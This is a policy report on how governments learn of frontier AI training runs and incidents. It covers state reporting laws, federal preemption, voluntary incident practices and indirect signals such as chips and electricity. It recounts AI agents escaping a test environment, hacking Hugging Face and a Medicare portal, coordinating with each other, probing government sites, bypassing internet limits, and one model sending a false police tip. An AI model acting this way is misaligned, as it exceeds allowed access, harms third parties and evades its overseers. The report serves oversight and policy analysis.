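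| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | June | August | 10 September | September |
| OpenAI agents probe US government sites | Summer | Not public | Date of OpenAI's warning not public | 25 September |
| OpenAI agent gets around internet limits in a training run | 20 September | By 25 September | Not public | By 25 September |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack with their usual safeguards off. Agents running on those models escaped the isolated test environment on 8 July. From 11 to 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI used only internally did most of this, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

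Hugging Face contained the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. By then it had reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The victim's report is the earliest known notice to any authority.

OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day, crediting its own security team with discovering the unusual activity (OpenAI, 2026). The technical report suggests that luck helped. The alert that started the investigation, on 19 July, concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which were not involved in the Hugging Face break-in. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them because of the attack. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, OpenAI might have taken much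 longer to find out.

OpenAI has not published the date it told the US government about the breach. A spokesperson said in July that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*, an unnamed source told Bloomberg that OpenAI had been in contact with the government since learning of the breach. Kratsios, the President's science adviser, had received a briefing by 23 July (CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*).

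OpenAI had earlier internal warnings. On 26 May agents doing other work reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the hacking tests, but on-call staff advised that the tests did not need to stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software server. The staff told the software's maker about the flaw on 6 July and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI later admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*).

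An official who heard about the May episode on the day it happened would have had 46 days' warning before the break-in. But in early July the OpenAI leaders responsible for incidents still did not know how significant the agents' messages to each other were. A report to the government at that point would probably have described a software flaw without mentioning that the agents had cooperated.

In July, the disclosures also revealed that OpenAI had a model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol that it did not plan to release. Officials might otherwise never have heard of it. Pre-deployment testing can miss such a model, and the EU's reporting rules may not cover it either, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out. Even after the technical report, the size and location of the model's training run were not public.

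### Anthropic's review and the Medicare portal

Anthropic checked more than 141,000 of its own hacking tests that summer and found three cases in which models had reached real systems, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. It disclosed them on 30 July. The tests dated back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In one case, a model published a malicious software package that was installed on 15 systems, including a security vendor's. Two of the affected organizations that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing.

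Three cases in 141,000 tests is one in 47,000, so an inspector who read 1,000 of the tests at random would have had about a 2 percent chance of finding any of them. Outside officials are therefore unlikely to find such events through spot checks, and depend on someone who can search all the records.

A testing firm with several customers may see a pattern before any one developer does. Irregular, an outside testing firm, traced its customers' disclosures to one underlying problem in a single test scenario. One of those customers was OpenAI, whose model had attacked a real website because a made-up target name matched a real address. It is not publicly known whether Irregular told the government.

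Anthropic missed at least one event for much longer. On 18 July one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and TechRadar reports that this went undetected for 72 days (until 28 September). The police had the tip itself but apparently did not know that it came from an AI model.

The Australian case took even longer to reach the authorities. In June an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and got around its access limits. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* reports that OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September and said it had found no sign that the agent had read patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public that month. It is unclear whether, or when, OpenAI separately told the US government.

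TechRadar puts the delay at 84 days, which dates the event to 18 June. OpenAI apparently discovered it in August, so at least 44 of those days passed before anyone at the company knew. Notice came 10 to 40 days after discovery. Better monitoring inside the company would have shortened the delay more than a strict reporting deadline, which would have affected only the time after discovery.

### Government websites and the training run of 20 September

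On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways over the summer. The agents read public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sites and gathered Census Bureau data, according to Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) adds that the agents reposted SEC information elsewhere on the internet without being asked, and found developer keys for Education Department data. The agents appear to have obtained only information that was already public.

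OpenAI warned the agencies, but the dates of those warnings are not public. Some of the information came from Transluce, an independent research lab that found traces of the agents' activity on the open web and brought them to OpenAI. Transluce also reported a crude, unsuccessful attempt to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The agents appeared to be OpenAI's, but the company had not confirmed this. Other activity targeted the Justice and Commerce Departments and sites in five states, though Transluce could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

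The Education Department reviewed its systems and found no effect on its website or databases. This finding also suggests that such activity is hard for a website's owner to detect. Most of the activity OpenAI had reviewed was routine research on public pages. An agent doing that research looks much like any other automated visitor, and the owner cannot tell that the visits come from a training run.

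The most recent of the five events happened during training. On 20 September an agent got around restrictions on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and disclosed the event within five days, much faster than in the Medicare case. By then OpenAI had spent two months looking for this kind of behavior.

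### Who noticed first

No US agency is publicly known to have detected any of the five events first. Hugging Face detected the July attack, the developers found most of the others in their own records, and Transluce added to what OpenAI knew about the government sites.

The government probably did not know in mid-July who was responsible for the Hugging Face case. If an agency did know, it apparently left both companies to work it out for themselves. Intelligence agencies may still have seen more than they have revealed. The FBI declined to comment on the case, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026).

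Relying on victims works only when they are good at security. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 attack events. When the safety filters of leading models blocked its staff from analyzing these events, they used an open-weight model on their own machines. Many organizations could not have done this, and two of the organizations Anthropic contacted had not noticed anything wrong.

An agency that received reports from everyone could have helped connect the evidence. OpenAI found a serious compromise of its systems on 5 July, and the name of an OpenAI server later appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. If both companies had reported to the same office, an analyst might have matched the two cases on 16 July instead of 20 July. That could have prompted OpenAI to stop the tests before agents attacked its systems again on 19 July, though it would have been too late to prevent the break-in.

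### OpenAI's pauses

Each time OpenAI paused work, it revealed something about its training. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack and of models derived from it. In August it announced its two-week pause in reinforcement learning, and it did not lift the hold on its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In late September it paused work on its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

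Officials could learn from the August announcement that OpenAI planned a very large training run and had not yet started it. Executive Order 14110 required this kind of notice, but OpenAI did not publish the run's size or site.

The cause and scope of the September pause are less clear. The Press Trust of India linked it to the incident of 20 September, and the Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times linked it to the probing of government sites. News reports described a halt to training, but OpenAI's statement referred to training, evaluation and inference "with tool-use". It is unclear whether this included pre-training, which does not need tools. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so it had either resumed some of the paused work by then or finished most of that model's training before the pause.

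No federal agency is publicly known to have checked that any of these pauses took place. Checking would not be easy. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another checkpoint still in light use. An official relying on the company's announcement could hardly have known about a checkpoint that the company itself took six more days to find.

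### The ten voluntary practices

On 12 May OpenAI's agents left their first message for one another. Two days later NIST held a workshop on AI incidents. A NIST presentation there, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguished the ongoing exchange of safety information from formally notifying a government body.

The ten practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA followed on 16 October. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes them in five stages:

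- prepare (practices 1 and 2): limit what agents can reach, build ways to stop them, and train staff to respond;
- detect (3 and 4): watch for unexpected activity, and make sure that agents can't interfere with the monitors;
- respond (5 and 6): preserve evidence and shut down the activity;
- recover (7): confirm that containment works before restarting;
- report (8 to 10): tell affected parties, notify the government and share information with the public.

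The guidance introduces the term "control incident" for a case in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. Under the guidance, developers should first meet their legal duties, such as reporting cyber incidents to CISA. They should then voluntarily tell CAISI and the NSA's AI security center about control incidents and near misses. These reports should explain why the agent acted as it did, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity report might list only the systems it had broken into.

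By this standard, OpenAI's May episode would have been worth reporting even though no outside company had yet complained. The voluntary reports have no known deadline. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes a request to inform the public "as early as feasible" and mentions a Senate bill that would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents. Some states also set their own deadlines.

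*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) had already proposed a much stricter rule, under which developers would have to notify an agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. It defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in the developer's "national security case", a structured argument that the system is safe enough. If a developer had claimed that its test environment was sealed, an AI agent reaching the internet would count as an incident even if it did no harm. This is a better trigger for reporting than damage, but the proposal calls for these cases before public deployment, so a research model that a company never intended to release might not have one.

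The October definition of a control incident also leaves out cases where an outsider hijacks an agent with hidden instructions, because the guidance treats the agent's actions as instructed. A foreign intelligence service taking over an agent during training would be at least as worrying as an agent misbehaving unprompted. Companies might have to report the intrusion under ordinary cybersecurity rules, but CAISI's AI specialists would not necessarily hear about it.

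One of the practices is that developers should assess the risks before a training run starts and proceed only if senior leaders are satisfied. A copy of that assessment would be especially useful to officials because they would learn in advance that a run was planned and what the company feared might go wrong. However, the published summaries of the guidance don't mention a request to send the assessment to the government, and a single assessment can cover several runs.

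Companies may be franker about near misses when reporting is voluntary, but the guidance could also make them more cautious. The National Law Review expects courts to use the guidance to judge whether a developer behaved reasonably, and advises companies to have lawyers direct incident investigations where appropriate, so that legal privilege protects the results. OpenAI's outside experts on the Hugging Face case were already assisting its lawyers. OpenAI still published a long technical report, so companies can disclose incidents even when lawyers are involved, but privilege gives them more control over what officials see.

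NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response and examine what AI-specific reports should contain, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A standard form would make reports easier to compare, though companies could still choose not to file them.

### The White House Accord

The Accord of 29 September applies directly to training. Its six signatories, listed in the White House's December statement as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed to four layers of oversight. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes them:

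1. internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access;
2. an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems;
3. an independent outside auditor that assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

Members of the Super Intelligence Force met the companies on 3 December and set dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards and will "aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance. The auditors may therefore start work a month before minimum standards are agreed.

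None of the announced terms requires the resulting reports to go to the government. If an auditor found that the monitors on a large training run had been off for two weeks, the auditor would tell the board committee, which could order a fix. If no agent had misbehaved, the company might decide that it had no control incident or near miss to report under the October practices. Officials could then remain unaware of the run, even if they knew who the auditor was.

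The White House can ask the companies for information. Its December meeting shows that it is following their progress, and the leaders of the Force include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which has its own inquiry into AI developers. But a company can decline an informal request or answer with a summary. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI.

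Sending the reports to the board is defensible because an auditor needs access to sensitive records, and a company will be more willing to open them if it does not expect every criticism to reach a political appointee. The board can also stop a run immediately, which CAISI cannot do. The Accord could therefore improve safety inside the companies, but it gives the government little new information. Requiring that CAISI receive a short notice of serious findings would help without handing over the full audit.

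### System cards and embedded evaluators

Officials at any agency can already read the system cards that developers publish with new models, for free and without a security clearance. Companies have also voluntarily disclosed awkward findings. In April, Anthropic reported that a researcher had challenged an early version of Mythos to escape an isolated system and send a message. According to Business Standard, the model did so, then took further steps, unrequested by the researcher, to reach the wider internet. This disclosure gave officials a warning about test environments three months before the attack on Hugging Face.

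A card published with the finished model comes too late to influence its training. The research model that did most of the work in July was not intended for release, so OpenAI had no launch at which to publish a card.

Evaluators who work inside the company could see such a model much earlier. On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same (Yeni Şafak, *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*, 2026). Depending on their access, these evaluators might follow successive checkpoints and internal use, and notice a new run when it starts. They could also question decisions while there is still time to change them. On 27 June, for example, one might have disagreed with the advice that OpenAI's hacking tests could continue.

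OpenAI's response to the attack shows what outside reviewers can add. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, examine the agents' behavior. METR found that nearly 700 agents had taken part, as AFP reported in *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). OpenAI also agreed that the two groups would publish the terms of their work, so readers could judge how much the reviewers had been able to examine. But the review began after the attack, at OpenAI's invitation.

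How useful embedded evaluators are to the government depends on whom they may talk to. Neither company is publicly known to have promised that its evaluators can report to an agency without the company's permission. The draft SAFE AI Act would avoid this problem by making the evaluators government staff. A private evaluator could serve nearly as well if its contract guaranteed the right to tell CAISI about a serious danger and protected it from dismissal for doing so. Without those terms, an evaluator might know about a dangerous training run for months while officials waited for the company to tell them.

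## Reports to the states and the effect of federal preemption

Since 1 January 2026, the largest AI developers have been legally required to report serious incidents and the risks of their internal models to California, not to the federal government. New York and Illinois will add similar requirements in January 2027. Federal officials can get some of this information second-hand. But the Trump administration is trying to override state AI laws, so the reports could stop before the federal government has arranged to receive them.

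### What developers must tell the states

The three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the main threshold in the revoked federal order. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts operations from both the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The rule that BIS proposed in 2024 left unclear whether to combine them.

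Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded company with little revenue could train a model of any size, and California would require only incident reports and a brief public notice at release. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the state's RAISE Act, uses the same thresholds. So does Illinois's SB 315, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

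| Duty | California, since January 2026 | New York, from January 2027 | Illinois, from January 2027 | Does it reach unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 | Yes, in general terms |
| Publish a report on each new model | By release | By release | By release | No |
| Summarize risks from internal use | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule | Every quarter, or on an agreed schedule | Yes |
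| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Yes |
| File a statement identifying the company | No | Every two years | Every year | It need not name any models |
| Hire an independent auditor | No | No | Every year from 2028 | Possibly |

None of these duties requires a company to announce a training run or give its size or location.

The published frameworks describe how a company looks for dangerous capabilities, when it allows extensive internal use of a model, and how it secures unreleased weights. Officials can learn the company's procedures from them, but not whether it has followed those procedures for a particular model. The frameworks are still better evidence than an ordinary company policy, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million in California. That penalty is small for such a company,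 which might worry more about a public lawsuit.

The summaries of internal risk are the most useful reports for following a model in training. In the earlier example, a company lets its engineers use a checkpoint from 1 April and plans to give the finished model to partners on 1 September. California could have a summary by the end of June, a month before the 30-day federal window for cyber testing would open. The duty applies even if the company never releases the model. But the company has to summarize only the assessments of catastrophic risk it has made, so a checkpoint it has not yet assessed may not appear. It can also choose a slower schedule if that schedule is reasonable, though in New York the regulator has to agree to any change.

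### Incidents that may not count

California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same narrow way. It is one of the following:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if this leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds;
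- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The reporting requirements have a serious omission, because a foreign intelligence service could copy the weights of an unreleased model without triggering a report, as long as nobody was hurt.

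Lawyers could disagree about whether the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had to be reported. Nobody is known to have been injured, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so only the last category might apply. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, but it is debatable whether they deceived the company, and they escaped during a test of hacking. If the attack did count, OpenAI, which discovered it on 20 July, had until 4 August to tell California. New York's deadline, had it been in force, would have been 23 July. OpenAI went public on 21 July, so neither deadline would have made the news public sooner. The agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal probably did too little harm to qualify, although a reporting law could usefully bring such events to light.

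The laws also leave a gap early in a run. They cover incidents involving a "frontier model", defined as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. On the 20th day of the earlier worked example, the latest checkpoint has been trained with about 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations. The company is already a frontier developer because it intends to pass the threshold, but it could argue that the checkpoint is not yet a frontier model. The interim wording of the 2023 federal order had much the same gap.

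### Company registers and audits

New York's company statement comes closest to giving notice of a training run. From January 2027, a large developer must have one on file before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's names, offices, owners and contacts. A newcomer's first filing would suggest that it had trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold, because the law's definition covers only such companies. The register would not show the company's later runs.

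New York's regulator decides what else the statement must contain. It could conceivably add a question about planned runs, and companies would then have to update their answers after any material change. Developers would probably object that the legislature intended a register of companies, not of training runs, and a court might agree.

The Illinois audits could reveal more. According to Latham & Watkins, the auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The audit covers compliance with the Illinois act, so the auditor checks whether the company followed its framework and does not assess whether the model is dangerous. The company may forbid the auditor to take copies or notes, and it sends the state only a redacted report. Even so, an auditor examining internal controls would have a good chance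 of noticing a large model the company had left out of its quarterly summaries.

### How a state report could reach Washington

Federal officials can read the published frameworks and model reports like anyone else. Companies may black out trade secrets and security details but must keep the full text for five years.

California's attorney general or its Office of Emergency Services may send confidential incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The clause does not mention the summaries of internal risk, and another provision requires the office to limit access to them to people with a specific need to know. New York's law lets its regulator share both incident reports and internal-risk summaries with other governmental entities. From 2027, federal officials will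 therefore have a better chance of learning about internal models from New York than from California, although neither state has to share the information.

It is unclear whether California has sent any reports to the federal government, and the law does not require the state to announce it. California's first annual summary of incidents is not due until January 2027, and it will contain anonymized totals that need not show what the state passed on.

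Both states exempt the confidential reports from their public records laws, but those laws don't govern federal agencies, which could withhold the reports only under the exemptions in the federal Freedom of Information Act. A cautious state might therefore send a short description without the company's name, which would be enough to warn other developers but not to investigate the incident.

Information can also reach the federal government by two routes that do not depend on the states' discretion. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which could be the FBI, within 24 hours. SB 53 also forbids developers to prevent certain employees from reporting to "a federal authority", or to punish them for doing so, if the employees reasonably believe that the company's activities create a specific and substantial danger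 of catastrophe. This protection covers staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who only runs the cluster would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### Complying with a federal standard instead

California may also accept compliance with a federal standard for incident reporting, if that standard is at least substantially equivalent to its own. The federal standard can be a law, a regulation or a guidance document, and it need not require reports to California. A developer that chooses this option tells the Office of Emergency Services, and then breaks California law if it fails to meet the federal standard. The state could make voluntary federal guidance enforceable against companies that opt in.

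The obvious candidate for a federal equivalent to California's 15-day rule is the set of practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued in October, which ask developers to tell CAISI and the NSA about control incidents and near misses. California would probably not regard them as equivalent because they have no known deadline, but NIST could add one when it revises its guidance on incidents. Participating companies would then report directly to federal experts, and the change would not require a vote in Congress.

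Developers would still have to prefer this option to reporting to California, and many might not, since the October practices cover far more events than SB 53. If a company did switch, California could stop receiving that company's reports. New York avoids this problem by requiring companies that use its version of the option to send the state a copy at the same time. Illinois has a similar option, according to Latham & Watkins.

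Federal officials could also ask a state for the reports it has received. State emergency agencies are used to working with the federal government on disasters, so a request from CISA might succeed, but it would be awkward while the Justice Department has a team whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.

### The campaign against state AI laws

Congress had twice refused to block these laws before that team existed. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. An attempt to add preemption to the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

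President Trump then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. It also directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, which has to persuade judges to overturn state laws. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that the President has no authority to eliminate state laws.

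Federal efforts to preempt state AI laws have achieved little so far. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but the state replaced that law in May 2026 before any court had ruled. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a draft statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". This argument looks weak against California's SB 53, which conflicts with no federal reporting scheme because none exists, and which allows companies to follow a federal standard if one is created.

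The administration has done better with persuasion. Utah's HB 286 would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate. The White House could have asked Utah to send copies of the incident reports to CAISI, which would have added almost no burden for developers.

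In March the White House proposed that Congress create a "minimally burdensome national standard". Members of Congress have offered several versions since.

### The federal bills

| Proposal (2026) | What developers would report | Effect on state laws | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, March | Audits of high-risk systems for political bias | Displaces only conflicting laws | No later version known |
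| Great American AI Act, June | Public safety frameworks, serious incidents and audits every six months | Blocks laws on AI development for three years | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July | Incidents and, apparently, public risk information and audits | Bars "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas | Introduced on 23 July |
| Representative Lori Trahan's revision, November | More kinds of incident, plus disclosures and audits on AI that builds AI | Displaces only weaker laws | Summary published; full text unreleased |

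Blackburn's draft, described in Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, is mainly about bias and protecting children and artists, so officials would learn very little about training from it.

The Great American AI Act would have required companies to report critical incidents to both federal and state regulators within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives were at risk. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that auditors would have had full access to records, staff and systems, and that penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The draft would also have extended the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That law protects companies that voluntarily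 share information about cyber threats.

The draft's three-year freeze on state laws drew most of the opposition, including a letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states. Trahan and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, then introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) quotes the act's ban on "new substantive obligations". A company could argue that the ban ends existing state duties as well as future ones, while a state would argue that the word "new" limits it to future duties.

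On 19 November Trahan published a summary of changes that would turn the ban into "floor preemption", under which state laws survive if they are more protective than the federal one. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. They also mention disclosures and audits in the revision for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. These disclosures could reveal something about training runs that the state laws miss, depending on when companies have to make them. None of the public summaries mentions a general duty to give notice of a run. The draft SAFE AI Act would come much closer to such a duty by placing government evaluators inside companies.

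Like the bill to codify CAISI, the FRONTIER Act will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first.

### What Washington would gain or lose

If a court struck down the state laws, or Congress blocked them without replacing them, the federal government would lose few reports that it is known to receive, but it would lose the chance to request the reports that states collect. New York's summaries of internal models would be the greatest loss, because no federal agency has a regular source for that information. Safety employees would also lose California's specific protection for reporting concerns to federal authorities. Most leading developers would probably keep publishing safety frameworks, since they did so before California required it, but states could no longer penalize them under these laws for misleading statements or for ignoring their own procedures.

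A court victory for the Justice Department's task force would end a state's reporting duty without replacing it, since a court cannot write a federal one. That would be an odd result for an administration that wants early warning of dangerous models.

If Congress replaced the state duties with a federal one, federal officials would receive reports directly and could ask follow-up questions. The value of those reports would depend on details that have had less attention than preemption itself. If a developer recognized a critical incident on 1 March, New York's rule would require a report by 4 March, while a 15-day federal rule would allow until 16 March. A federal law that copied the states' definition of an incident would also not cover most thefts of model weights. Congress could fix both problems and require advance notice of large training runs, which no state law does. But the June draft's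 audit and transparency rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. If states had repealed or stopped enforcing their own laws by then, the federal government could have no more information than it does now.

Without preemption, the state reporting duties would continue and probably spread. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Doug Fiefia, the Republican author of Utah's bill, plans to reintroduce it. The states would collect more information, but the federal government would still depend on what they chose to share. To follow one developer, federal officials would have to deal with several state offices, each with its own confidentiality rules. Congress could still add a federal duty, and companies above the threshold already have the staff to comply with it.

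### One federal recipient or several

The strongest reason for a single federal recipient is that an office that receives every report can connect them, as in the Hugging Face case. Federal analysts can also compare the reports with classified intelligence. The NSA may know that a foreign service is attacking two developers, while a state emergency office may have nobody with the clearance to be told. A single federal file would also be easier to protect than copies in several state capitals. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, told a conference on 1 December that catastrophic risks that cross state lines are a matter for the federal government (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

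The cost argument for preemption is much weaker. Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade association, told the same conference that inconsistent state rules weigh most heavily on smaller businesses. That may well be true of AI laws in general, but the frontier laws mostly exempt small companies and hardly differ from one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the frontier laws have effectively created a national standard. Schruers's association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from an assumed faster adoption of AI, so the estimate has almost nothing to do with requiring a few large companies to file quarterly summaries.

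The best case for keeping the state duties is that they already exist and that no president can revoke them the way Trump revoked the federal one. State regulators also don't answer to the White House, as CAISI increasingly does. If federal officials ignored an alarming report, or used it against a company they disliked, a state with its own copy could warn the public or sue. States have also legislated faster, with three enacting frontier laws in a little over nine months while Congress enacted none. Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

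The need to inform the federal government is a convincing reason to send reports to a federal office, but not to make that office the only recipient. A company can send the same report to two offices, as New York already expects of companies that follow a federal standard. Sending reports to states as well does add security risk, but Congress could limit it by keeping the most sensitive material, such as details of how a company protects its model weights, out of the states' copies.

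Floor preemption would let both levels of government regulate, but it could produce years of litigation over which laws are "more protective". New York's 72-hour deadline is stricter than a 15-day federal one. If the federal law also covered near misses and thefts of weights, a developer could argue that the federal law was more protective overall and stop reporting to New York while the courts decided. Congress could prevent that by exempting reporting duties from the preemption clause.

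## Chips, electricity and financial filings as indirect evidence

A developer that reports nothing to any government still has to buy or rent chips, find electricity for them and raise the money for both. Chip makers, utilities, satellite companies and investors keep records of this activity. Federal agencies hold some of these records and can buy others, but nobody collects them to track AI training.

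| Evidence | Federal holder | Original purpose | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-license applications | BIS | Controlling foreign access to technology | Before the chips ship |
| Import records | Customs and Border Protection | Collecting duties, enforcing trade law | Within weeks of the chips' arrival |
| Grid-connection requests | Mostly utilities and grid operators, many of them under federal oversight | Planning the grid and sharing its costs | Often years before the power is on |
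| Proposed data-center survey | Energy Information Administration (EIA) | Energy statistics | The following year |
| Satellite images | Any agency can buy them | Many uses | Within days |
| Listed companies' accounts | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Protecting investors | Up to 40 days after a quarter ends, or 60 after a year ends |

### Chip sales and company accounts

The government's chip records are most detailed for exports. An exporter that needs a license must tell BIS who is buying the chips and how many. Sales within the United States need no license, so BIS may know more about a few thousand chips bound for the Persian Gulf than about several hundred thousand in Tennessee. Many of the chips sold domestically still pass through US customs, because most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan. However, the importer may be a server maker that resells them, so the customs records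 need not name the developer.

Sales figures are more useful for national totals. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard et al., 2026), from the federal Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, combines data on equipment shipments with models of how much power each device and its cooling use. It estimates that data centers could use 11.8 percent of American electricity by 2030. Nobody can use that total to learn about one company's cluster.

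Listed companies also have to report their capital spending, purchase commitments and major contracts. In June 2025, Oracle disclosed a cloud contract that would bring in more than $30 billion a year starting in its 2028 fiscal year. Oracle did not name the customer, but news reports later identified it as OpenAI. An official who read the filing would have known, about two years in advance, that someone had reserved an enormous amount of computing power, but not what it would be used for.

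A privately held developer does not have to file such accounts. Companies can also sell bonds privately to large institutions without filing the offering document with the SEC. Investors who buy a data center's bonds may therefore know more about its tenant and power supply than any federal agency does.

### The new electricity surveys

The federal government does not yet measure the electricity use of individual data centers. Surveys of utilities usually divide customers only into broad classes such as residential and industrial, according to Grist's *Where Data Center Electricity Use Is Soaring Highest*. An earlier pilot study by EIA, the Energy Department's statistics agency, surveyed 50 data centers and received nine answers (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In 2024 EIA used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners but had to stop after two of them sued, according to Reuters'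 *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*.

In March 2026, EIA launched three voluntary pilots covering 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). On 27 November it proposed a national survey, Form EIA-872, for every data center designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year. The agency had described the pilots as a step toward a mandatory survey, but did not specify in the November notice whether companies would have to respond. Comments are open until 26 January 2027.

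The first survey, in 2027, would collect figures for 2026. EIA would therefore receive data covering a February 2026 training run at least ten months later, with the run's electricity use not separated from the rest of the site's annual consumption. Under a 2018 confidentiality law, EIA would publish only totals and generally could not share a site's answers with another agency except for statistical purposes, so CAISI could not use the survey to look up a particular cluster.

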